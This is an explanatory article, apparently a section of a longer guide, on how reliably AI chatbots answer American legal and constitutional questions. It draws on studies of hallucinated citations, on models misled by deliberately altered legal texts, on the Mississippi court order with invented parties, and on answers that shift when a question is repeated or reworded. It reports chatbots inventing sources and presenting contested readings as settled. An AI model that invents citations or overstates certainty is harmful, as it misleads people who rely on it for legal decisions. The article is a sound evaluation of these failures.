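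The researchers judged whether each response was correct and whether its sources supported it. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained false information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. A response that stated the law correctly but cited a case that didn't support it therefore counted as a hallucination. They called a response incomplete if the tool refused to answer, gave accurate information that missed the question, or made factual claims without citing anything. The remaining responses counted as accurate.

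| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 17% | about 18% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | about 33% | about 25% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | under 25% | about 17% | over 60% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than the legal tools, so retrieval helped. But the low rate for Ask Practical Law AI is misleading, because the tool rarely gave a complete answer. Excluding incomplete responses, more than 40% of its answers contained a hallucination, compared with about 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

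A tool can invent a passage even when it has a legal database to search. Westlaw's tool, for example, said that a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules made deadlines "jurisdictional", meaning that a court loses its power to act once a deadline passes. The rules contain no such paragraph, and the Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *Kontrick v. Ryan* makes the claim itself unlikely to be true. Lexis+ AI got constitutional law wrong by applying an abortion standard from a case that *Dobbs* had overruled.

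Magesh and colleagues give several reasons why retrieval falls short in law. The answer to a legal question often lies in a line of decisions rather than a single document, and a new question may have no document that settles it. Search software mostly ranks documents by how closely their wording matches the question, but a close match may come from the wrong state or decade, or concern a special exception. For instance, an overruled abortion decision shares most of its vocabulary with the one that replaced it. Even when the search finds the right document, the model may follow the version of the rule that was more common in its training text.

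These error rates are too old to apply to current products. The tests date from 2024, and developers have since replaced GPT-4 several times. The researchers also wrote the questions to expose weaknesses, so the rates were probably higher than a lawyer would have seen in ordinary work. But the legal tools drew on databases that legal publishers maintain, an advantage that free chatbots lack. A chatbot's search covers the open web, which mixes court opinions with blog posts and campaign material.

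### ChatGPT beside newer legal products

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, published a later test, *VLAIR*, in October 2025. It compared ChatGPT with the legal research products Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Law firms supplied 200 questions on American law, with model answers and the sources they expected to see. In July 2025, Vals AI collected the products' responses, along with answers from practicing lawyers, who could use any research tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded them without knowing which came from which product.

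Accuracy made up 50% of each score, authority 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%. The authority mark depended on whether the answer cited relevant and valid legal sources. ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, the same as the average of the three legal products, which ranged from 78% to 81%. On authority, the legal products scored an average of 6 points higher than ChatGPT. ChatGPT's overall score was 74%, which implies a combined mark of roughly 70% for authority and presentation. The lawyers scored 69% overall, lower than all four AI products, partly because graders gave their shorter answers only partial credit.

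ChatGPT did better on conclusions than on sources in this test, as it had in the Just Facts test, but the gap was much smaller. On a question that required a survey of all 50 states, it gave a correct and complete answer but relied mainly on a handful of public sources without enough authority. On eight questions it said it could not find the documents it needed. It often answered anyway from its training, and sometimes earned partial credit. A reader who sees that admission should treat the rest of the answer as unsourced, even though it may be right.

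ChatGPT did better than the legal products on authority for one category of question, those that needed the latest information. Vals AI attributed this to web search, which ChatGPT used by default, while legal products often search only their own databases. The open web may be a better source for a question about a ruling from last week.

ChatGPT probably did better in this test than it would in ordinary public use. Vals AI tested ChatGPT Team, a paid plan. The prompts included instructions on where to look, such as "Search federal case law to answer this question", which a member of the public would be unlikely to add. The questions came from private legal practice and did not focus on the Constitution. Companies could withdraw their products before publication, and Vals AI had a customer relationship with at least one participant.

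The authority score also combines missing, weak and false citations, so you can't tell from it how many cases ChatGPT invented. The models very likely improved between Lexis+ AI's 65% in 2024 and ChatGPT's 80% in 2025, but you can't tell how much from these scores, because the two studies used different questions and scoring.

### When the supplied text is misleading

Retrieval also adds the risk that a model will rely on a bad document. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) measured this risk with 1,127 multiple-choice questions about European Union law. Each question concerned two officially linked legal acts, such as one that repealed, corrected or extended the other. The acts dated from 1953 to 2025. Each question had four options, one of them correct, so guessing would score 25%.

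The researchers tested each model with no documents, with the correct documents, and with altered versions of them. To make the altered versions, they had another AI model rewrite the documents in chunks. The rewrites changed when a rule took effect, where it applied, its exceptions or its relation to another rule, or added a misleading side issue. They never stated a wrong answer outright, but a reader who believed them would reason toward one. The instructions allowed the tested models to ignore text that seemed incomplete, irrelevant or misleading.

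| Model | No documents | Correct documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

With the correct documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash made almost no mistakes. With the altered ones, six of the seven models, including Gemini, did worse than guessing, so the false text had steered them to particular wrong answers and not just confused them. Gemini had answered 70.5% of the questions correctly with no documents at all, so in many cases the false text replaced a correct answer it could have given unaided. The damage was worst on questions about one act implicitly repealing another, where Gemini's score fell from 98.8%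 to 4.7%.

When the researchers altered only a fifth of the chunks to include false text, GPT-OSS 20B scored 35.7%, well below the 53.9% it scored with no documents. Its score fell steadily as the altered share rose.

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models are more easily misled by false text, perhaps because they are better at justifying whatever they are given. The table only partly supports this. Llama-3.1 8B held up best against the altered documents but also gained least from the correct ones, so it may have relied less on documents in general. The researchers also argue, based on a parallel test with medical questions, that the problem is worst in law. The two GPT-OSS models did hold up much better in medicine, scoring above 50% with altered text, but four of the seven models scored even lower on the altered medical texts than on the legal ones.

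This evidence is indirect for American constitutional law. EU legislation consists of numbered acts, and an official database records how each one affects the others. American constitutional law comes mostly from judicial opinions, where the binding part is harder to pick out. A model has also been trained on far more text about *Brown v. Board of Education* than about most EU regulations, which might make it harder to mislead about *Brown*. Familiarity doesn't guarantee this, though, since Gemini answered 86.9% of the medical questions correctly without documents but only 18.8% with altered documents.

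The experiment also differs from ordinary use because the researchers supplied the documents, so the models did not have to search for them, and deliberately included subtle false passages. A web search is more likely to return an outdated page or a one-sided summary than a forged statute. None of the seven models tested is the one that free users of ChatGPT or Claude now get. Even so, the difference between the second and third columns shows how much a search-based answer depends on which pages the chatbot found. An answer that links to the court's own opinion therefore deserves more trust than one that links to an advocacy group's account of it.

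### The Mississippi order

Legal professionals miss invented authorities too. Vals AI reported that by October 2025 there were more than 370 known instances worldwide of practitioners using AI to prepare court filings that contained hallucinated citations or incorrect legal analysis. In the Mississippi case that produced *Cousins*, the court's own order contained invented material.

The case concerns House Bill 1193, a 2025 law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programs in Mississippi's public schools and universities. Teachers, students, parents and organizations sued in June 2025, and on July 20 Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked the law. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that his order listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and cited declarations from four people who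 do not appear in the court record. It says the order also attributed four phrases to the law, including "critical race theory", that are not in its text, an error that a word search of the bill would have caught.

State officials pointed out the errors two days later. The court removed the order from the public docket and replaced it with a corrected version that carried the original date. When the officials asked the court to restore the first version to the record, it refused and called the mistakes clerical. The corrected version fixed the errors the officials had noticed but still cited *Cousins*, which a search by name would have exposed. The citation remained even though the news site Mississippi Today publicly questioned it that same month.

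Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Wingate in October 2025 to ask about the role of AI. Wingate replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant", and that the draft had reached the docket without the usual review. Perplexity normally searches the web before it answers, so access to search evidently did not prevent the errors. It is unclear exactly what the clerk asked it to do.

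Wingate also issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while a case proceeds, and the state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi. At oral argument, one judge asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*.

On October 22, 2026, a Fifth Circuit panel threw out the injunction and ordered the case reassigned to a different judge, but imposed no sanction. Judge Jerry Smith's opinion described "extraordinarily grave errors" and found that Wingate had also misread Supreme Court precedent. A second judge joined the opinion, and the third agreed only with its final paragraph, which states the outcome.

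The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional, so the challengers may still be right. In the meantime, as Arrington reported, Mississippi can enforce the law again. The challengers can ask the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the case. The opinion includes ten pages of instructions for the next trial judge on how to read the law and which precedents to apply.

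## Law that has changed and cases not yet decided

A chatbot can give an outdated answer because a court overruled a precedent after the model's training ended. It can also misdescribe a recent decision that was covered by its training. If the courts have not yet decided a question, any firm answer is a forecast. Web search helps with the first two problems, but it cannot find a ruling that no court has made. Birthright citizenship, the rule that a child born in the United States is a citizen, is a useful example because the Supreme Court was considering a challenge to it until it decided *Trump v. Barbara* on June 30, 2026.

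### Decisions that come after training

A model's training text ends at a date that developers call the training cut-off. They usually release the model some months later, and people keep using it for months after that. Unless the model searches for newer information, its answers cannot reflect anything the courts did after the cut-off.

A chatbot whose training text ends even a few weeks ago can miss major rulings, because the Supreme Court issues many of its biggest decisions at the end of its term. The Court's *Opinions of the Court* page lists 73 numbered decisions for the term that began in October 2025. The Court issued 28 of them in June 2026, including seven on the last two days of the month. A model whose training text stopped at the end of May would lack 33 of the 73.

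One of the June decisions changed the textbook answer on whether Congress can protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from being fired by the president. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court upheld a law that let the president remove them only for cause, such as neglect of duty. According to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2026), President Trump removed two commissioners in 2025 without giving such a cause, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled that Trump had the power to remove her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). A model trained before that date would probably still answer that Congress can protect the commissioners, and cite a real case in support.

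If a model's training data included only the headline of *Trump v. Slaughter*, its answer could contain the opposite mistake, that the president may now dismiss the head of any independent agency. The Court found in a separate, narrow ruling the same day that the administration had failed to let a Federal Reserve governor argue her case before firing her.

A newer model trained on text about a change in the law may still repeat the old rule. Lawyers and students wrote about *Humphrey's Executor* for 90 years, so for some time the old rule will appear on far more pages than the new one. Either this imbalance or an early training cut-off could explain why o1 answered that the Supreme Court had no ethics code.

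### What the Court decided about birthright citizenship

The Fourteenth Amendment grants citizenship to people born in the United States "and subject to the jurisdiction thereof". In *United States v. Wong Kim Ark* (1898), the Supreme Court held that a man born in San Francisco to Chinese parents was a citizen. Most lawyers took the decision to cover every child born in the country, with a few exceptions such as the children of foreign diplomats.

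On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that denied citizenship at birth to children born in the United States if their father was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident and their mother was in the country either unlawfully or lawfully but temporarily. The government argued that *Wong Kim Ark* protected only children whose parents had their permanent home, or domicile, in the United States, because the opinion repeatedly mentioned that Wong's parents did.

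Lower courts blocked the order, and the Supreme Court heard the case on April 1, 2026. A chatbot asked that month whether a baby born to parents on tourist visas was a citizen should have answered yes under existing precedent, and warned that the government disputed this and that a ruling was due within months. A plain yes would have turned out to be right, but it would have left out that the outcome was still uncertain.

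In *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), the Supreme Court held that children born in the United States to parents who are there unlawfully or temporarily are citizens at birth under the Fourteenth Amendment. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the amendment adopted the English common-law rule, under which birth in the sovereign's territory was enough, however short the parents' stay. He read "jurisdiction" as the country's power to govern the people within its borders, including visitors. He also concluded that the reasoning of *Wong Kim Ark* ruled out a domicile requirement.

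The vote is easy to misreport because the justices split differently on the order and on the Constitution.

| Justices | Voted against the order? | Joined the constitutional holding? |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan, Barrett, Jackson | Yes | Yes |
| Kavanaugh | Yes, because it violated a federal statute | No |
| Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch | No | No |

The order lost by six votes to three, but only five justices supported the constitutional holding. The National Constitution Center's *In birthright citizenship opinions, a major constitutional disagreement* explains that if the Court had relied on the statute alone, Congress could have amended it to adopt Trump's policy. The constitutional holding prevents that while it stands, but a later Court could overturn it if one of those five votes changed.

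The dissenters also disagreed with one another. Just Security, a law and policy website, discussed a House bill that would deny citizenship to children whose mothers had entered or remained in the country unlawfully. Justice Samuel Alito's reading of the Constitution would clearly allow the bill. Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch took a different view, under which many of the children excluded by Alito's reading would still be citizens. A chatbot is right if it says that three justices would have upheld the order, but wrong if it attributes the same theory to all three.

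### Grok before and after the ruling

The legal news site JURIST has published two conversations about citizenship between Grok and L. Ali Khan, an emeritus law professor at Washburn University. The second, *'How Would a Newborn Declare Allegiance?'*, took place on the day of the ruling. In his introduction, Khan recalled that Grok had predicted a year earlier that Thomas and Alito would uphold the birthright citizenship clause, and noted that both had dissented.

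The earlier transcript contains no such prediction about the executive order. Khan (2025), in *‘Do you like mass deportations, Grok?’*, asked about Trump's threats against two people who were already citizens, the comedian Rosie O'Donnell, who was born in New York, and Elon Musk, who became a citizen in 2002. Grok's forecasts about Thomas and Alito concerned whether Musk could lose his citizenship. It answered that both would probably protect him unless the government proved fraud in his naturalization, and that Alito might be more open to revocation if it did. It called specific comments from Thomas "speculative". *Barbara* did not test these forecasts. Accounts of what a chatbot predicted evidently need checking against the transcript.

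On the day of the ruling, Grok correctly answered that the Citizenship Clause covers nearly all children born on American soil, whatever their parents' immigration status, and that the Court had reaffirmed *Wong Kim Ark*. But Khan had already written in the question that the Court had upheld birthright citizenship by six votes to three and struck down the order. Grok could have produced the rest from older writing about the case, so the correct answer doesn't show that it had found the opinion. Grok's answer did not mention Kavanaugh or the five-to-four split on the Constitution.

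Grok's account of Alito's dissent was much weaker. Grok first answered that he had written separately to stress immigration policy and the authority of Congress, and later that he focused on the parents' allegiance and domicile, but domicile was Thomas's test. Alito (2026) argued in *Trump v. Barbara* that a person born in the United States is a citizen only if no obligation to a foreign power impairs his allegiance. According to the majority opinion, this depended on whether another country would automatically make the child its national, "whether he is domiciled here or not".

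The mistake affected Grok's later answers. Khan asked how Alito would treat a child whose parents had "lived here for centuries" but hated the country. Grok replied that the child would probably not qualify because the parents lacked "primary allegiance", and agreed that the state might have to assess their loyalty. That phrase comes from the government's brief and Thomas's dissent. Under Alito's test, as the majority described it, the parents' feelings about the country would not matter. The child would probably be a citizen, because a family that had lived here that long would be unlikely to pass on a foreign nationality.

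Grok also described Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's concurrence inaccurately, attributing to her the argument about the common law that Roberts had made for the majority. Her opinion begins with a different point, that the amendments adopted after the Civil War were meant to end caste in general and did more than remedy slavery.

This is one conversation, and Khan did not report which version of Grok he used or whether it searched the web. The errors fit the pattern in SCOTUSblog's test, where models got the main rulings of famous cases right but went wrong on details. The separate opinions in a new decision are a particular risk because news reports usually cover them in only a sentence or two, and a model that lacks the text can substitute arguments typical of the justice.

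### Where web search helps and where it fails

A chatbot that searches the web can find a Supreme Court ruling the day it comes out, because the Court posts its opinions online as it releases them. But the chatbot may answer from training alone, without searching, when a question does not look like a request for news.

Some pages are out of date. Another website hosts a copy of Wikipedia's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), printed on May 5, that still describes the case as pending. Wikipedia's own article now reports the decision, but the old copy matches a search for the case name just as well. The date at the top of the printout is easy to overlook, and a program that fetches only a passage from the middle of the page may not receive the date.

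Other pages are current but oversimplify the ruling. Greenberg Traurig's *Supreme Court rejects effort to limit birthright citizenship* (2026) reports a six-to-three decision that the order conflicted with the Fourteenth Amendment, and Democracy Docket's *Supreme Court strikes down Trump’s attempt to eliminate birthright citizenship* (2026) says much the same. The Court ruled against the order by six votes to three and held that it violated the amendment, but a reader who combines those facts will wrongly conclude that six justices agreed about the Constitution, and a chatbot may too. NPR's *Supreme Court upholds birthright citizenship on constitutional grounds* also refers to a "6-3 opinion" and qualifies the count only later, so a model given only the opening paragraphs would miss the correction.

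The experiment with altered European laws found that models tend to rely on the documents they receive, so an error on a page is likely to reappear in the answer. A good source reduces this risk. The Supreme Court's docket page, *No. 25-365* (2025), records in a single entry who wrote and joined each opinion. It describes Kavanaugh as "concurring in the judgment and dissenting in part", which a lawyer would understand to mean that he agreed with the result but not with all of the ruling. A model still has to interpret that phrase correctly, and the entry doesn't give his reasons.

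### Forecasts of Supreme Court decisions

When a case is pending, a chatbot can report what the lower courts have decided and what each side argues, and it can predict the result. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested how well GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 make such predictions, using every case that the Supreme Court heard and decided on the merits in the term that began in October 2025. The Court heard 59 cases that term, according to *The Supreme Court in review* (Bomboy, 2026), so a full set of predictions would include roughly 500 votes by individual justices for each model. All four models were released before the Court issued its first opinion of the term, so they could not have learned the results in training.

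The models predicted some aspects of the decisions with surprising accuracy, but Stillwell and Harrington concluded that the usual measures made them look better than they were. A forecast can be scored by case, on whether it picked the winning side, or by justice, on how many of the nine votes it got right. Much of the models' accuracy by justice came from the Court's ordinary ideological alignment rather than analysis of the particular case.

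A model's score for predicting each justice's vote means little until it is compared with the score of a simple rule that requires no knowledge of the case. One such rule assumes that the six justices appointed by Republican presidents will side with the Trump administration and that the other three will not. In *Barbara*, this rule gets six of the nine votes right, or 67%, but picks the wrong winner. The result is the same in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case from the same term about police access to phone location data.

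The four models also predicted ideologically divided decisions too often, especially in politically prominent cases, some of which the Court resolved on narrow and often technical grounds. One likely reason is that people write far more about the Court's bitter splits than about its unanimous rulings, so splits look more common in the training text than they are. The public mostly asks about prominent cases, where this error is worst. A chatbot's prediction that the justices will divide along party lines in a case in the news therefore deserves some skepticism.

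A forecaster can predict the Court's decisions correctly fairly often without being able to explain the law. An earlier statistical model, which Digital Trends' *Machine learning algorithm can accurately predict Supreme Court outcomes* describes, used a database of past cases and correctly predicted 70.2% of the Court's decisions and 71.9% of the justices' votes between 1816 and 2015. Crowds of human forecasters have done better. *Crowdsourcing Accurately and Robustly Predicts Supreme Court Decisions* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) reports 80.8% accuracy by case from combining many people's predictions. These figures come from other periods, so they can't be compared directly with the results for 2025.

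### Three predictions in Chatrie

The predictions in *Chatrie* can be compared with the Court's reasons. After a 2019 bank robbery in Virginia, the police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to hand over data about phones near the scene. Google first supplied anonymous data for every phone within 150 meters during a one-hour period. The police then chose some of those phones for more data, and finally chose some of the owners to identify by name, including Okello Chatrie. The main constitutional issues were whether obtaining the data was a search under the Fourth Amendment and whether the warrant was valid.

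On June 17, 2026, 12 days before the ruling, the National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) published predictions from CoCounsel, Harvey and Lexis Protégé, three products for lawyers. Each product received the same briefs, oral argument transcript and part of the case record, along with the same instructions to predict every justice's vote and draft an opinion. The test had to come before the ruling because the products might otherwise have found the result in a database. The article does not identify which product made which prediction.

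| | Platforms 1 and 2 | Platform 3 | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Reverse, 5–4 | Reverse, 7–2 | Vacate and send back, 6–3 |
| Kavanaugh's vote | For the government | For Chatrie | For Chatrie |
| Barrett's vote | For the government | For Chatrie | For the government |

All three platforms correctly predicted that the Court would not let the lower court's judgment stand, even though 14 of the 15 appeals judges had voted against Chatrie, and each got eight of the nine votes right. But a rule of always predicting reversal would also have gotten the outcome right. The Supreme Court chooses which cases to hear, and in recent decades it has overturned roughly two-thirds of the judgments it reviewed. The three answers were also not independent, because the platforms had the same documents and instructions, and each platform ran only once.

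The platforms did less well on the reasons. They expected the Court to require a judge to supervise more closely when the police narrow the list of phones and ask for names. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court decided only that obtaining the location data was a search, because people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in it. It left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Jackson and Justice Sonia Sotomayor would also have held that the later steps violated the Fourth Amendment, but no other justice joined them.

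Platform 3 correctly predicted that Kavanaugh would side with Chatrie, but it gave the wrong reason. It said he would do so because no judge had supervised the later steps, but he joined the majority opinion, which did not decide that issue. All three platforms also predicted that Alito would rely on the good-faith exception, which lets prosecutors use evidence that the police obtained under a warrant they reasonably believed was valid. The Court had agreed to consider only the separate question of whether the police violated the Fourth Amendment. The platforms did better with Gorsuch, predicting that he would emphasize property rights. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* confirms that he preferred a property theory. He had set out that approach in an earlier case about phone location data, so a model could have based its prediction on his past writing.

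A correct prediction of who will win a case is weak evidence that the argument behind it was sound, because a case usually has only two possible winners and many arguments can lead to either one. The reasoning matters to anyone who wants to apply the ruling to another situation. A person who accepted the platforms' reasoning might believe that the Court had set new rules for geofence warrants, when it had left their validity undecided. Until the lower courts settle that question, a chatbot can report that getting the data counts as a search, but a plain yes or no on whether such warrants are constitutional is a prediction.

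## Questions on which judges disagree

No court has decided whether presidents can pardon themselves, so a reader can't look up whether a chatbot's answer to that question is right. There are still three ways to judge the answer. One is to treat it as a forecast and wait for a ruling. Another is to compare it with a ruling in a similar case, though a two-to-one decision might have gone the other way with a different judge on the panel. The third is to check whether the answer accurately describes the dispute, including who holds each view and why. Only the third test needs no ruling, so a reader can use it as soon as the chatbot answers.

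When judges disagree and a question has no settled answer, experts can't easily supply a substitute. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), two law graduates read pairs of arguments for the same side of a disputed case and picked the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, and would have agreed on about 90 by guessing.

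When judges disagree on a question, a single confident answer from a chatbot is misleading, even if a court later reaches the same conclusion. Suppose a shop owner asks whether her town may ban signs in her window, and a chatbot replies that it may not. She might pay for a lawsuit without learning that judges have disagreed about similar bans. She also does not know whether the chatbot would have given the opposite answer if she had asked again.

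### The same question twenty times

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) measured how often models contradict themselves on hard legal questions. The study used 500 federal appeals court decisions in which two judges outvoted a third. OpenAI's o1 condensed each case into five paragraphs, three on the facts and one with the best arguments for each side. Its instructions were to make the two sides equally strong and not to hint at who had won. It also changed the names, because the original opinions were almost certainly in the models' training data.

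Each model had to say which party should win. The researchers asked every question 20 times in identical words, with the temperature at 0, the setting meant to remove chance from the choice of words. They defined stability as

stability = times the most frequent answer appeared ÷ times the question was asked

If a model picks one party 14 times out of 20, its stability on that question is 70%. With only two possible answers, stability cannot fall below 50%. The researchers called a model unstable on a question if even one of the 20 replies differed from the rest.

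| Model | Questions with unstable answers | Share of the 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 215 | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 | 50.4% |

In a test on 50 of the questions, o1 was unstable on 14 (28%). It runs only at a temperature of 1, so its result is not directly comparable with those of the other models.

GPT-4o's 43% is the share of questions counted as unstable, not the share of replies that differed. One differing reply in 20 was enough for a question to count. A model with 98% stability on a question would still give at least one differing reply in 20 about a third of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰). For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, a disproportionate share of the unstable questions had stability just below 100%.

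The answers varied even at a temperature of 0, which is surprising. The companies do not publish enough detail to establish why, but one possible cause is rounding. Computers round as they add, so the result of a long sum can depend slightly on the order in which the hardware adds the numbers. If two possible next words are almost tied, that small difference can decide which one the model picks, and the choice affects the rest of the answer. Chat apps normally add random sampling as well, so their users may well see more variation than the researchers did.

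One question on which all three models were unstable concerned commercial speech, such as advertising. Under *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), a restriction on truthful advertising must be no more extensive than necessary to serve the government's interest. The Supreme Court later explained that this requires a reasonable fit, not the mildest possible restriction, which still leaves room for argument about what is reasonable. The models sometimes upheld the restriction in the question and sometimes ruled the other way, depending on whether they found that it met this standard.

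A legal expert compared pairs of contradictory replies from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The replies gave different weight to the same arguments. The shop owner would therefore find it hard to notice this kind of instability from a single answer.

The researchers also compared the models' choices with the courts' rulings. GPT-4o agreed with the court 53.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 52.9% and Gemini 1.5 46.4%. They report that all three rates are statistically different from 50%, but they calculated their margins of error as if each model's 10,000 replies were independent. Those were 20 replies to each of 500 questions, and replies to the same question are mostly repeats, so 500 is a fairer sample size. That gives a margin of about 4.4 points, so none of the models did clearly better or worse than a coin toss.

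The models agreed with one another much more often, between 70% and 79% of the time. This may be because o1's summaries leaned toward one side despite its instructions, or because the companies train their models on similar text by similar methods. Either way, a second chatbot's agreement is weaker support than it seems. The models were much less alike in which questions made them unstable, and only 24 questions did so for all three.

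The test covered all kinds of federal law, and many of the cases did not involve the Constitution. The models also received a fuller account of each dispute than most people would type. The result applies best to constitutional standards that work like the one in *Central Hudson*, such as those that require a court to decide whether a search was "reasonable" or a burden "undue".

### What a few matching answers prove

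Repeating a question is an obvious way to look for instability, but a few repeats reveal little. If a model's stability is *p* and its replies are independent, the chance that *n* replies all match is

*p*ⁿ + (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that every reply gives the usual answer, and the second is the chance that every reply gives the other one. At 70% stability, three replies all match 37% of the time (0.343 + 0.027), and five all match about 17% of the time.

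| Stability | Three replies all match | Five replies all match |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 70% | 37% | 17% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% |

Suppose a reader initially thinks that a model's stability on a question, meaning how often it gives its more common answer, is equally likely to be 70% or 90%. Three matching replies make 90% only about twice as likely as 70%, and five make it about three and a half times as likely. At 70% stability, about one in 14 sets of three matching replies would consist entirely of the model's less common answer.

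Opposite answers to an identically worded question are far more informative than matching ones, because they show that the model can give either answer. Matching answers show only that the model tends to give one answer, which may not be the one a court would reach.

### Newer models

Suttle and Lillis tested later models on 15 split decisions, five from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's American set and the rest from England and Wales and from Ireland. They first gave each model the facts and the legal question and recorded how often it gave its most common answer. In a separate test, they added an argument for each side, then asked again with the order of the sides reversed. The ranges below cover two settings for how much the model reasons before answering.

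| Model | Gave its most common answer | Switched sides when the order changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95–97% | 16–18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 89–93% | 14–17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89–92% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89–90% | 22–23% |
| GPT-5 nano | 72–86% | 31–58% |
| Magistral Small | 71% | 38% |

The first column gives average stability, while the earlier study counted questions on which the answer varied at least once, so comparing the two sets of figures does not show how much models have improved. But instability persists in newer models. The worst results came from small models, the kind that free plans tend to use, although Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearly as stable as GPT-5.1.

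Suttle and Lillis conclude that changing the order affects the models well beyond their ordinary instability. The evidence is clearer for some models than for others. If a model gives its usual answer 97% of the time, asking it the same question twice should produce opposite answers at most 6% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was that stable at its higher reasoning setting, but it switched sides 18% of the time when the order changed, so the order probably mattered. At 92% stability, chance could account for switches in up to 15% of pairs, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11%. These comparisons are rough because the models saw no arguments in the stability test.

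Stable answers were no more likely to match the courts. In the main experiment, four AI models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the arguments for both sides. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly favored one party in 13 of the 15 cases, but that party had won in court in only six of them. GPT-5.1 clearly favored one party in 11 cases and picked the actual winner in five. Fifteen cases are too few for a precise rate, but the result resembles that of the larger study, where agreement with the courts was about what a coin toss would produce.

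### Two readings of the Third Amendment

Two models can also give different answers because they interpret a word differently. Coan and Surden asked GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus whether the Third Amendment would keep the governor of Colorado out of a private house. GPT-4o answered no, based on the literal meaning of "soldier", while Claude answered yes on the grounds that the amendment's purpose is to protect homes from the government, which would cover other officials too.

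To reach any of those readings, an interpreter also has to decide whether the text or its purpose controls, whether to use the words' meaning in 1791 or their meaning today, and how much weight to give the practical effects. Judges argue openly about these choices, but a person who asked only one of the two chatbots would have had no reason to suspect they existed.

Coan and Surden write that neither answer was "incorrect" in any straightforward sense. That description fits the two conclusions but not Claude's explanation, which said the amendment "has been interpreted" that broadly and so presented a debatable reading as one that courts had already adopted.

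Both models could describe the disagreement when asked to. Coan and Surden's yes-or-no question didn't ask for various perspectives, but when they tried a version that did, ChatGPT set out textualist, originalist, structural, privacy and federalism readings.

Small changes in wording may also affect a model's answer. Coan and Surden suggest that calling the governor a "government official" could push a model toward the broader reading, though they did not test this. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested rewording on similar questions about whether an ordinary term covers a particular case. It gave 15 models several versions of each of 138 scenarios, some with the order of the answer choices reversed or a negation added. In 2,061 of the 2,070 model-scenario pairs, the model gave both possible answers across the versions. A single differing reply was enough to count, so the figure overstates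 how evenly the models' answers were divided.

Asking again in the same words might not have revealed this. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), a study of models that act as judges, found that repeated and reworded questions test different kinds of stability, and that a model can gain one while losing the other. A chatbot could give the shop owner the same answer ten times, then reverse it when she writes "prohibit" instead of "ban".

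### How a stated method changes the result

Coan and Surden also tested what happens when the user specifies how to interpret the Constitution. They told ChatGPT (running GPT-4) and Claude 3 Opus to act as a Supreme Court justice and write a three-page opinion based on the law as of June 1, 2022. Each opinion had to open with a clear yes or no, so it could not merely describe the dispute.

One question, at issue in *Dobbs*, was whether all bans on elective abortion before viability, the point at which a fetus can survive outside the womb, are unconstitutional. The other, at issue in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), was whether the Court should overrule *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), which had allowed universities to consider race in admissions. The 2023 decision ended that practice in its familiar form.

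The researchers asked each question with four different instructions. One named no method, and another asked for the liberal living constitutionalism of Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall. A short originalist instruction told the model to follow the text's original public meaning. A longer one added that this meaning is often unclear. It treated the meaning as clear only if at least 75% of the public at the time would have recognized it, and otherwise allowed a justice to turn to precedent, moral reasoning and other considerations. The two models gave the same answer in every case.

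| Instruction | Are all bans before viability unconstitutional? | Should the Court overrule *Grutter*? |
|---|---|---|
| No method named | Yes | No |
| Liberal living constitutionalism | Yes | No |
| Originalism, short version | No | Yes |
| Originalism, long version | Yes | Yes in the results table, no in the text |

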